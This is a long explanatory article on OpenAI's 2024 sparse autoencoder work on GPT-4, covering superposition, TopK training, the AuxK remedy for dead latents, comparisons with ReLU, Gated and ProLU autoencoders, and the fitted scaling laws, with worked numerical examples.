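# OpenAI's sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and the end of the Superalignment team

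## What a sparse autoencoder is and why OpenAI built one for GPT-4

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into simpler parts. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes partway through reading a text and produces an approximate copy, built from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will match something a person can recognise, such as a legal citation or a closing bracket. In June 2024, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported that OpenAI had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on its language model GPT-4. The researchers came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of aligning AI systems smarter than people and had disbanded three weeks before the results appeared.

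### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms that vector, and the numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Activations change from token to token, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

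GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The layers of a transformer communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream starts as the original token vector, and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. According to the paper, the vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

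Neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because most are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret because it has no neurons to inspect. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself.

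### Superposition

The best-known explanation for why a neuron would respond to both citations and Korean comes from researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company. It treats each feature, a pattern in the model's activity that is thought to stand for a concept, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a model can store more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

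In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

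The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but it works only as long as they seldom occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading the vector along that feature's own direction gives 1. Reading it along either neighbour gives cos 72°, about 0.31, and along either of the two far directions gives cos 144°, about −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the far readings, and a modest threshold removes the near ones, so the network recovers the feature cleanly. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each with strength 1, the reading along each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so the method fails.

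This is easier for large models, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most concepts are also rare, so a given sentence involves very few of them. But Elhage and colleagues studied toy models, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models whose activations were so sparse that superposition could not arise, and the neurons were still mixed. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favors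 the mixed neuron. They gave up on producing clean neurons this way and turned to decomposing an ordinary model after it was trained.

### The baseline autoencoder

Let x be the activation vector for one token, with *d* entries. An encoder turns x into a list z of *n* numbers, and a decoder turns z into x̂, the approximate copy. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's paper on the GPT-4 work, take their baseline from Bricken and colleagues:

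z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training sets the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_pre and b_enc. Each of the *n* entries of z is a latent. A latent has a row in W_enc, which determines what makes it active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the copy. The copy is b_pre plus the sum of these columns, each weighted by its latent's value. The columns form the dictionary. A latent is part of the autoencoder and may or may not capture a feature of the subject model, the language model under study, though researchers often call the latents themselves "features".

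Ordinary autoencoders compress, with *n* smaller than *d*. Here *n* is larger, often by a great deal, and with that much room the network could copy its input while finding no structure in it at all. The loss function has to rule this out:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is λ, a number the researcher chooses, times the L1 norm of z, which is the sum of the sizes of all the latents. Every active latent adds to the loss, so training favours copies that use few of them.

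Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents. But L0 changes in jumps, and training by small adjustments needs a slope to follow, so the L1 norm is used instead. This makes active latents too weak. Suppose a single latent's direction has length one and matches the input exactly, and its correct strength is *a*. The loss is then (*a* − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = *a* − λ/2, so the latent is too weak by λ/2. Raising λ to get a sparser code makes this error bigger. The L1 penalty can also shrink without the code becoming sparser, because halving every latent and doubling every column of the decoder leaves the copy unchanged and cuts the penalty in half. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding the columns at length one.

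### From image patches to language models

The loss function is older than language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, minimised squared error plus a sparseness penalty on small patches cut from ten photographs of the American northwest. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, or L1. Most of the 192 patterns the algorithm learned were short edges at particular places, angles and scales, much like those that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, although edges were not built into the algorithm. This result is still a good part of the reason to think that sparseness can uncover real structure in data.

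Their method had no encoder, so it had to search step by step for the right coefficients for every image, which was slow. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey replaced the search with one matrix multiplication, then kept the *k* largest values and set the others to zero. They tested this on handwritten digits and pictures of toys. They also found that when *k* is small, some hidden units never get picked, so training never adjusts them and they stay "dead". This problem grows with scale.

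OpenAI's interpretability researchers tried to explain individual neurons before they turned to autoencoders. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a much older OpenAI model. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fired on. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions agreed with the real values. Of the explanations for all 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work, which has the same title, that the vast majority scored poorly.

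Part of the trouble was that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than human contractors did. But OpenAI also suggested that each neuron might represent many distinct concepts and so have no short description. Wrong explanations could also score well. Leo Gao and colleagues recall a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the incorrect explanation that it fires on every "stop" got a high score. Six of the nine people who wrote the GPT-4 autoencoder paper had worked on the neuron project, where Gao had already experimented with looking for directions.

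In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored the latents as Bills and colleagues had scored neurons. On average, the latents scored higher than single dimensions of the stream, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The lead was clear in the early layers but had almost disappeared by the last one. Individual scores varied, with the first five latents in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

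Cunningham and colleagues got more persuasive evidence by intervening in the model. One latent was active on certain apostrophes, and removing its contribution from the stream mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. This is what one would expect if the model uses the latent's direction to write possessives. A score based on matching descriptions to activations cannot show whether the model uses a direction in this way.

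Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October with far more data and a smaller model, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors from it and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, studying the one with 4,096 in detail. More training data made the latents sharper. They reported that they had looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but had not found a satisfactory one. They took no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are merely a convenient description.

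By then OpenAI was training its own autoencoders. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, lists one that OpenAI made in December 2023 for GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. In March 2024 the Superalignment team released *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024), a tool that drew on such autoencoders. A researcher gives it a prompt and asks why a small model chose one token over another. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and latents that contributed, shows an automatic explanation for each, and traces the connections between them. The researcher can also intervene while the model runs and see how the output changes. William Saunders, who managed a team of four on this work, described its aim in *William S's Shortform* as understanding features "in context".

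### Why millions of latents

Nobody was worried about any of these models. When OpenAI published the neuron explanations, it wrote that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment. To do that, it needed a dictionary for GPT-4, and there were reasons to think the dictionary would have to be enormous.

Each latent adds only one direction to the copy. If the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, some features must go missing or share a latent with others, and sharing brings back the mixed meanings the autoencoder was supposed to remove. A model that can discuss algebraic rings, write code and translate between languages presumably represents a great many concepts, most of them rare. Gao and colleagues based this hypothesis on GPT-4's broad capabilities, and nobody had counted its features.

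Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 256 latents for every neuron in a one-layer model. As a rough estimate, the same ratio would give about 2.6 million latents for a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, a plausible length for a large model. This does not account for the additional information a large model contains. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model might take billions or even trillions of latents. If so, 16 million would cover a small fraction of the model's features.

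OpenAI judged that past methods had not been shown to scale well. The largest dictionary in Anthropic's 2023 paper was less than a hundredth the size of the one OpenAI wanted. Anthropic did publish much larger ones for its Claude 3 Sonnet model a few weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the paper on 6 June 2024, and Gao and colleagues credit it to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". With it, OpenAI released code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and an online viewer for browsing the latents of both the GPT-2 and the GPT-4 autoencoders. OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders could look at examples of its latents but could not run it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, quoted the viewer's notice that only 65,536 features were available, about 0.4% of 16 million,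 and that the example texts came from The Pile, a public dataset, instead of OpenAI's own training data.

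## The training method: TopK activation and the prevention of dead latents

OpenAI's autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as the baseline, but it enforces sparsity without a penalty. Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU with TopK, the rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

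The decoder is unchanged, and the main loss is now just the squared error, ||x − x̂||². Gao and colleagues credit the suggestion to their co-author Gabriel Goh. TopK lets a researcher set the number of active latents in advance, instead of guessing a value of λ for an L1 penalty, training the autoencoder and then counting how many latents are active. This also makes it easier to compare autoencoders.

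TopK alone does not prevent dead latents, the units that stop activating during training and never activate again. Dead latents were the bigger obstacle to training an autoencoder with millions of latents, and the rest of the method deals with them.

### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of tokens, 131,072 in most of OpenAI's experiments. For each token, the autoencoder's input is the residual stream vector at one layer of the subject model.

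Gao and colleagues first normalize each input vector by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing the result by its length, so that every input has length one. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others. Squared error grows with the square of the length, so without normalization the same relative error would count over a hundred times as much on the first token as on the rest.

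The encoder then subtracts b_pre and computes one number for every latent. A small example shows what happens next. Suppose the activation has only three numbers, (20, 12, 9), and the autoencoder has six latents with *k* = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the subtraction of the average and set b_pre to zero. The vector has length 25, so the normalized input is x = (0.80, 0.48, 0.36). Partway through training, the autoencoder might look like this:

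| Latent | Encoder output | After TopK | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| 6 (dead) | 0.20 | 0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

A ReLU would remove only latent 5 and leave the other five active, while TopK keeps only latents 1 and 2. The decoder adds their columns to get x̂ = 0.80 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.48 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.80, 0.48, 0). The copy is missing the third number, so the error is (0, 0, 0.36) and the squared error is 0.1296.

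AuxK is an extra loss that trains dead latents to reproduce the error left by the live ones. Latent 6 is the only dead one in this example, and its contribution would be 0.20 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0.12, 0.16). Subtracting this from the error leaves (0, −0.12, 0.20), which has a squared length of 0.0544. OpenAI typically multiplies this loss by 1/32, which gives 0.0017, bringing the total loss for the token to 0.1313.

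The update then changes the weights to lower the total. The squared error depends only on latents 1 and 2, so its gradient adjusts only those, tilting their columns slightly toward the missing third number. The AuxK term changes latent 6, lowering the second entry of its column and raising the third. It also increases the latent's output, because 0.288 would fit the error better than 0.20. This token doesn't change latents 3, 4 and 5. If many tokens have the same gap, latent 6 will come to point along the third number. The latent's output can then reach the top two on a token where that number is large, so the latent is no longer dead.

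The last operation rescales each decoder column to length one. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would move latent 1's column from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.058), which is slightly too long, so the column is divided by its length. OpenAI used the Adam optimizer, which sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients. Gao and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points along the column before Adam uses it, so that the averages don't include changes the rescaling would undo. The rescaling is optional here because there is no L1 penalty, which training could otherwise lower by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. They kept it because it still lowered the error slightly.

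Makhzani and Frey proved that the *k* largest outputs belong to the right latents under certain conditions. Suppose the input is an exact weighted sum of *k* columns, each of length one, and the encoder measures how far the input points along each column. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two columns. The *k* largest outputs then pick out the right latents if *k*μ is no more than half the ratio of the weakest strength in the sum to the strongest.

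With *k* = 32 and all strengths equal, this condition requires that no two columns overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and any dictionary much larger than that must contain a pair of columns that overlap by at least about 1/√768, or 0.036. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for OpenAI's autoencoders of this kind. They may still choose latents well, because the theorem covers the worst case and training can move the encoder's rows away from the decoder's columns. But there is no reason to expect a single matrix multiplication to find the best latents or their best strengths.

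### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

In the one-latent calculation for the baseline, the L1 penalty lowered the latent's activation by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a latent that should activate at 1 activates at 0.9. Because the reduction is a fixed amount, weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. A feature of strength 0.2 is halved to 0.1, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less is reduced to zero.

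Wright and Sharkey derived the same result in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* (2024) and checked it on Pythia-70M. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the inputs' length. They then gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, froze the encoder, and retrained the decoder and the scaling factors without the penalty. This cut the squared error by about 9%. It also undid about 24% of the harm to the model's predictions caused by replacing the real activations with reconstructions.

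Their measurements did not fully match the formula, which has no term for how often a feature occurs. Latents that activated more often needed a larger correction, with a correlation of 0.79 between the correction and the logarithm of the frequency. The one-latent calculation predicts the direction of the bias correctly but doesn't fully describe real autoencoders, which have many overlapping latents.

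Removing shrinkage can also make latents harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to replace the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations and so doesn't push them to shrink. The resulting autoencoders had a better trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness to the model, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much less interpretable, which the researchers traced to many more latents being active very often, some on over 10% of inputs. They couldn't fix the problem and put the idea aside. So TopK shouldn't be judged only by how well it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity.

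To test whether TopK avoids shrinkage, Gao and colleagues ran a refinement test. They recorded which latents a trained autoencoder activated on each token, kept those latents and the decoder fixed, and searched for the non-negative activation strengths that gave the lowest squared error. In the example above, the search would raise the reading of 0.9 back to 1. If an autoencoder shrinks its activations, the search should mostly raise them.

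This happened with ReLU autoencoders. With TopK, the changes were smaller and were not biased in either direction. This is good evidence that TopK removes the bias, as expected, since it has no penalty to cause it.

However, the search noticeably improved both kinds of autoencoder's reconstructions and the subject model's predictions from them. TopK encoders therefore also get strengths wrong, but they don't consistently set them too low. Even after refinement, the ReLU autoencoders were still worse than the TopK ones. The test doesn't change the decoder or the choice of latents, so the remaining difference must come from one or both of those, which means shrinkage is only part of the problem with an L1 penalty.

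### Dead latents

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens, or about 76 batches. This threshold is generous, because a working latent would normally activate many times in that period. One of their test autoencoders had about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and *k* = 32. If it used all its latents equally, each would activate about once every 65,000 tokens, or 150 times in 10 million tokens. Without any remedies, up to 90% of the latents died. That leaves perhaps 200,000 working latents in an autoencoder that takes as much compute to train as one with 2 million, and the reconstruction error is also substantially worse. In a larger autoencoder that Anthropic had trained, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

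Ordinary training can't revive a dead latent because it never adjusts latents that TopK doesn't pick, but this doesn't explain why so many die. Anthropic suggested that in L1 autoencoders, some latents never find a useful direction to add to the reconstruction. Whenever such a latent activates, it increases the loss, so training reduces its activation until it hardly fires. TopK has no L1 penalty to speed this up, but a latent that adds a useless direction still increases the squared error.

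OpenAI's first remedy gives every latent a useful direction from the start. It initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's row in the encoder matches its column in the decoder. The directions themselves are random. To see why this helps, suppose that only one latent is active. If its output is z and its column is w, with length one, the squared error is

||x − zw||² = ||x||² − 2z(w · x) + z²

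When a new latent's row matches its column, z equals w · x, and activating the latent lowers the error by z². If the row and column are instead unrelated random directions, w · x is usually close to zero, and activating the latent raises the error by about z².

The two directions match only at the start of training and can diverge afterwards, whereas Cunningham and colleagues kept them identical throughout. Gao and colleagues found that initializing them to match substantially reduced both the reconstruction error and the number of dead latents. Anthropic had the same idea at about the same time. A later recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability notes, sets the starting weights so that roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input, which the researchers thought was important for avoiding dead latents.

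Researchers had also tried to keep units alive during training. Makhzani and Frey started with a large *k*, such as 100, and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training, so that early on every unit had a good chance of being among the *k* largest. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new weights that pointed toward inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly. OpenAI's second remedy, AuxK, is gentler because it adds a term to the loss, which makes small changes at every step.

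The general form of AuxK follows the example with six latents. Let e = x − x̂ be the error of the main reconstruction. Take the k_aux dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, and let ê be the sum of their columns, each weighted by its output. The full loss is then

||x − x̂||² + α||e − ê||²

Gao and colleagues typically set k_aux to 512 and α to 1/32, and found that the exact values did not matter much. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training, because it reuses the encoder's output for every latent, including the dead ones, and computing that output takes the most work. On very large runs, the AuxK loss was occasionally NaN (not a number), and they set it to zero when this happened to stop the run from collapsing.

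AuxK resembles "ghost grads", a method that Anthropic had introduced a few months earlier. Ghost grads improved results a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference. A bug had also applied the method to every latent at the start of training, dead or not, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not understand well why and when the method helps.

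OpenAI's results with AuxK were more encouraging. In the tests with 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and the matched initialization. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. In the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents, 7% were dead at the end of training, or a little over 1 million.

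However, the 90% and 7% figures come from autoencoders of different sizes trained on different subject models, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Gao and colleagues did not report a run on GPT-4 with 16 million latents and no remedies. They also ran out of compute before their GPT-4 autoencoder converged, so some of its dead latents might have revived with more training.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found limits to AuxK when it applied TopK and AuxK to a weather forecasting model. OpenAI's remedies worked better than the alternative, but autoencoders with a low *k* took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they had many, and some never did.

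AuxK also can't revive latents whose output is negative on every token. OpenAI's code applies a ReLU to the outputs of dead latents too, so these latents contribute nothing to ê and get no gradient. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to outlier dimensions, positions in the activation vector whose values are far larger than the rest, as one possible source of such latents. If an outlier is always large and positive, a latent with a negative encoder weight at that position may never get a positive output. OpenAI's autoencoders should be less exposed to this than some, because b_pre starts at a central point of a data sample (the geometric median), and subtracting it removes much of any constant offset.

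The definition of death creates a different problem for very rare concepts. A latent for something that comes up once in 50 million tokens would count as dead most of the time, even if it worked perfectly, and AuxK would then keep pulling it toward common errors. Gao and colleagues write that one activation per 10 million tokens is "in some sense the minimum density", although the small coefficient on AuxK may let some latents activate less often. This limit matters if a huge dictionary is meant to capture rare concepts.

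### TopK against ReLU, Gated and ProLU

Others had already proposed ways around shrinkage when OpenAI published its paper. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into a gate that selects which latents are active and a second part that sets their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer reduces the strengths.

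The gate is either on or off, so it provides no gradient for training. The loss therefore needs an extra term, which *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives as the squared error of a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate values and a frozen copy of the decoder. This term trains the gate to select useful latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gated autoencoders solved shrinkage and needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

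ProLU, proposed by Glen Taggart in 2024, instead sets any latent's output below a positive threshold to zero and passes larger outputs through unchanged. In the example with six latents, a threshold of 0.4 would keep latents 1 and 2, as TopK does. Training the threshold requires an approximate gradient, and OpenAI tried two versions.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on two measures, one of which was normalized MSE, the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. With 32,768 latents and the same number active in each method, TopK had a lower error than ReLU and ProLU and an error comparable to Gated's. With 128 latents active, its lead over ReLU grew as the dictionary got larger, which is encouraging for a method meant for millions of latents.

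The other measure was downstream loss, the language model's prediction loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. TopK beat every alternative on this measure, including Gated, in autoencoders with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small. Its downstream loss was also lower at the same squared error, so its errors did less harm to the model's predictions. The GPT-4 results were consistent with this, but Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs.

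Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK performed best overall. The evidence that it beats ReLU is strong, but the case for it over Gated depends on the downstream loss and on TopK being simpler, since it has no second set of encoder outputs and no penalty to tune. In replies to readers, they added that TopK had been consistently better than every alternative they tried in extensive small-scale tests, which was part of why they were fairly confident when they launched the big run.

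Dead latents don't explain TopK's lead, because the other autoencoders had about as many or fewer. OpenAI's researchers also made a reasonable effort to tune the other methods, trying four learning rates and five penalties for ReLU, and three learning rates and five penalties for Gated. Still, they were comparing other people's methods with one they had spent much longer refining. They also had to interpolate some of the other methods' results at 128 active latents, because only TopK lets researchers set that number exactly.

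Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a penalty strong enough to give the same sparsity. Some of the benefit of TopK is therefore available without using it in training.

### A fixed number of latents

Since nobody knows which *k* gives the most interpretable latents, it would be useful to train one autoencoder and choose *k* later. This would work if the autoencoder learned a progressive code, in which the largest latents give a rough copy of the input and each further latent improves the copy.

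Gao and colleagues tested this by changing *k* after training. Using fewer latents than in training made the copy progressively rougher, as expected. A slightly higher *k* improved the copy a little, which Makhzani and Frey had also seen in 2013. Raising *k* further made the error substantially worse, although the effect on downstream loss was milder. Gao and colleagues describe this as "some sort of overfitting" to the value of *k* used in training.

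The example with six latents shows how this can happen. If *k* goes from 2 to 3, latent 3's output of 0.30 adds (0.18, 0.24, 0) to the copy. But latents 1 and 2 already account for the first two numbers, so the copy overshoots and the squared error rises from 0.13 to 0.22. Training did not correct latent 3's output on this token because TopK always discarded it. Gao and colleagues report that the largest discarded output in OpenAI's autoencoders is almost always substantially positive.

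Their fix, Multi-TopK, trains with two values of *k*. If L(*k*) is the squared error with *k* latents, the new loss is L(*k*) + L(4*k*)/8, so an autoencoder with *k* = 32 must also reconstruct its input well with 128 latents. This was enough to produce a progressive code for every *k* they tested. Multi-TopK makes reconstruction slightly worse at the original *k*, so Gao and colleagues recommended training a separate autoencoder for each *k* of interest.

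TopK also gives every token exactly *k* latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. The code applies a ReLU after TopK, which could in principle let a token use fewer, but the *k* largest outputs are almost always positive. Gao and colleagues list this fixed number among the method's limitations and call it "likely suboptimal". They would prefer to fix the average number of active latents and let the number vary from token to token.

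Some of their own observations support this. Tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, possibly because the residual stream contains more features by then, yet TopK gives them no more latents than earlier tokens. In GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active latents track a token's position in the text, one growing stronger toward the end and the other toward the beginning. Both seemed to be active less often than they should be, probably because TopK sets them to zero when their values are low.

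TopK in effect picks a new threshold for each token, just low enough to let *k* latents through. Replacing it after training with a single threshold for all tokens lets the number of active latents vary. Gao and colleagues found that with ordinary TopK autoencoders, the single threshold worked as well as TopK only when the average number of active latents stayed below the training value of *k*. With Multi-TopK, the two gave nearly the same error throughout. Later methods let the number vary during training too. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, describes a method that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than *k* latents and others fewer.

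## Scaling laws and the 16-million-latent run

Because few latents died, OpenAI could train very large autoencoders, but it still had to choose how many latents to include and how many tokens to train on. Runs at GPT-4 scale cost too much to settle this by trial and error. Researchers who train language models plan large runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs and used to predict larger ones. Gao and colleagues did the same for autoencoders. They measured reconstruction error by normalized MSE, where 0 means a perfect copy of the activations and 1 means a copy no better than the average activation.

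### Two ways to set a training budget

L(C) is the lowest error that an autoencoder can reach with a given amount of compute, C. The researcher can spend the compute on more latents or on more tokens and picks the mix with the lowest error, even if that autoencoder would still improve with more training. The idea comes from language model training. Anthropic's researchers had applied it to autoencoders in April 2024, although their loss combined error with sparsity. For GPT-4's activations, Gao and colleagues found

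L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is a fraction of the compute that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4, the main phase of its training. With a billionth of that compute, the formula gives an error of 0.41. A ten-millionth gives 0.31, and a hundred-thousandth gives 0.24. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, so halving that part of the error takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The smallest autoencoders did not fit the curve.

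Gao and colleagues nevertheless call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People want predictions from a language model, so it makes sense to aim for the lowest prediction loss the available compute allows. With an autoencoder, researchers want the latents and have little use for the reconstructions. Low reconstruction error is only a sign that the latents may be good, and it is a less reliable sign when comparing autoencoders with different numbers of latents.

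A larger dictionary can convey more with the same *k*. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits with 131,072 latents and about 650 with 16.8 million. The larger autoencoder should therefore copy its inputs more accurately, even if its latents are no more meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary would have a latent pointing in every direction, so it could copy any input perfectly with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues describe such an autoencoder as "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

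Later evidence supports their caution. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers hundreds of open autoencoders, found that gains on proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did slightly worse than other designs on those metrics but were much better at keeping features separate, and this advantage grew with scale.

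L(N) is the error that an autoencoder with N latents reaches when trained to convergence, the point where more tokens no longer lower the error noticeably. It is a bound on how well the training method can do at that size with unlimited compute. Because L(N) is measured at convergence, it doesn't favor larger autoencoders that are undertrained. But it still involves comparing errors across dictionaries of different sizes, so the objection about information applies to it too.

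The drawback of L(N) is that it requires a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. On GPT-4, doubling the latents takes about 57% more tokens. Each token also takes twice as much compute, because the encoder computes an output for every latent, so the total compute grows as n^1.65. By this rule, training 16.8 million latents to convergence takes about 3,000 times as much compute as training 131,072.

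The token rule can't hold forever, because if the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of latents, each latent eventually gets almost no data to learn from. Gao and colleagues mention one exception: an infinitely wide autoencoder needs no training because its random starting directions already cover every input. They doubt that this matters at realistic sizes.

The best learning rate for L(N) is also about four times smaller than the best one for L(C), and the largest rate at which training still converges falls as 1/√n. In practice, Gao and colleagues would prefer to train more than L(C) prescribes but less than L(N) requires.

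### Error as a function of latents and sparsity

The error at convergence depends on *k* as well as *n*, since an autoencoder that can use more latents per token makes better copies. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both, using autoencoders trained on GPT-4:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain *n*, so it is a floor that more latents can't remove. The fit has six constants:

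| Constant | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | sets the overall size of the first term |
| β_k | 0.26 | changes the first term with *k* |
| β_n | −0.017 | lowers the first term as *n* grows |
| γ | −0.042 | makes extra latents more effective at higher *k* |
| ζ | −1.32 | sets the overall height of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | lowers the floor as *k* grows |

Take *k* = 32, whose natural logarithm is 3.466. The parts of the first exponent without *n* add up to −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466 = 0.401. The multiplier on ln n is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163. The exponent of the floor is −1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466 = −1.615. Taking exponentials gives a much simpler formula:

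L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The table below applies the law to three dictionary sizes. The middle one is 2^24 latents, or about 16.8 million, which is presumably what "16 million" refers to.

| Latents | First term, *k* = 32 | Total error, *k* = 32 | Total error, *k* = 128 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.34 | near the top of the fitted range |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | extrapolation |
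| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | extrapolation |

The extrapolated numbers are rough guides. The curves that Gao and colleagues plot for this law cover dictionaries on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The dictionary in the second row is 128 times the size of the one in the first, and the dictionary in the third row is more than 7,000 times that size. Gao and colleagues also warn that their separate fits for error, tokens and learning rate are noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates.

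Within the fitted range, raising *k* lowers the error without adding latents. With 131,072 latents, going from *k* = 32 to *k* = 128 lowers it from 0.42 to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 with *k* = 32 would take about 2.4 million latents. But at *k* = 128, a person trying to understand a token has 128 active latents to look at instead of 32.

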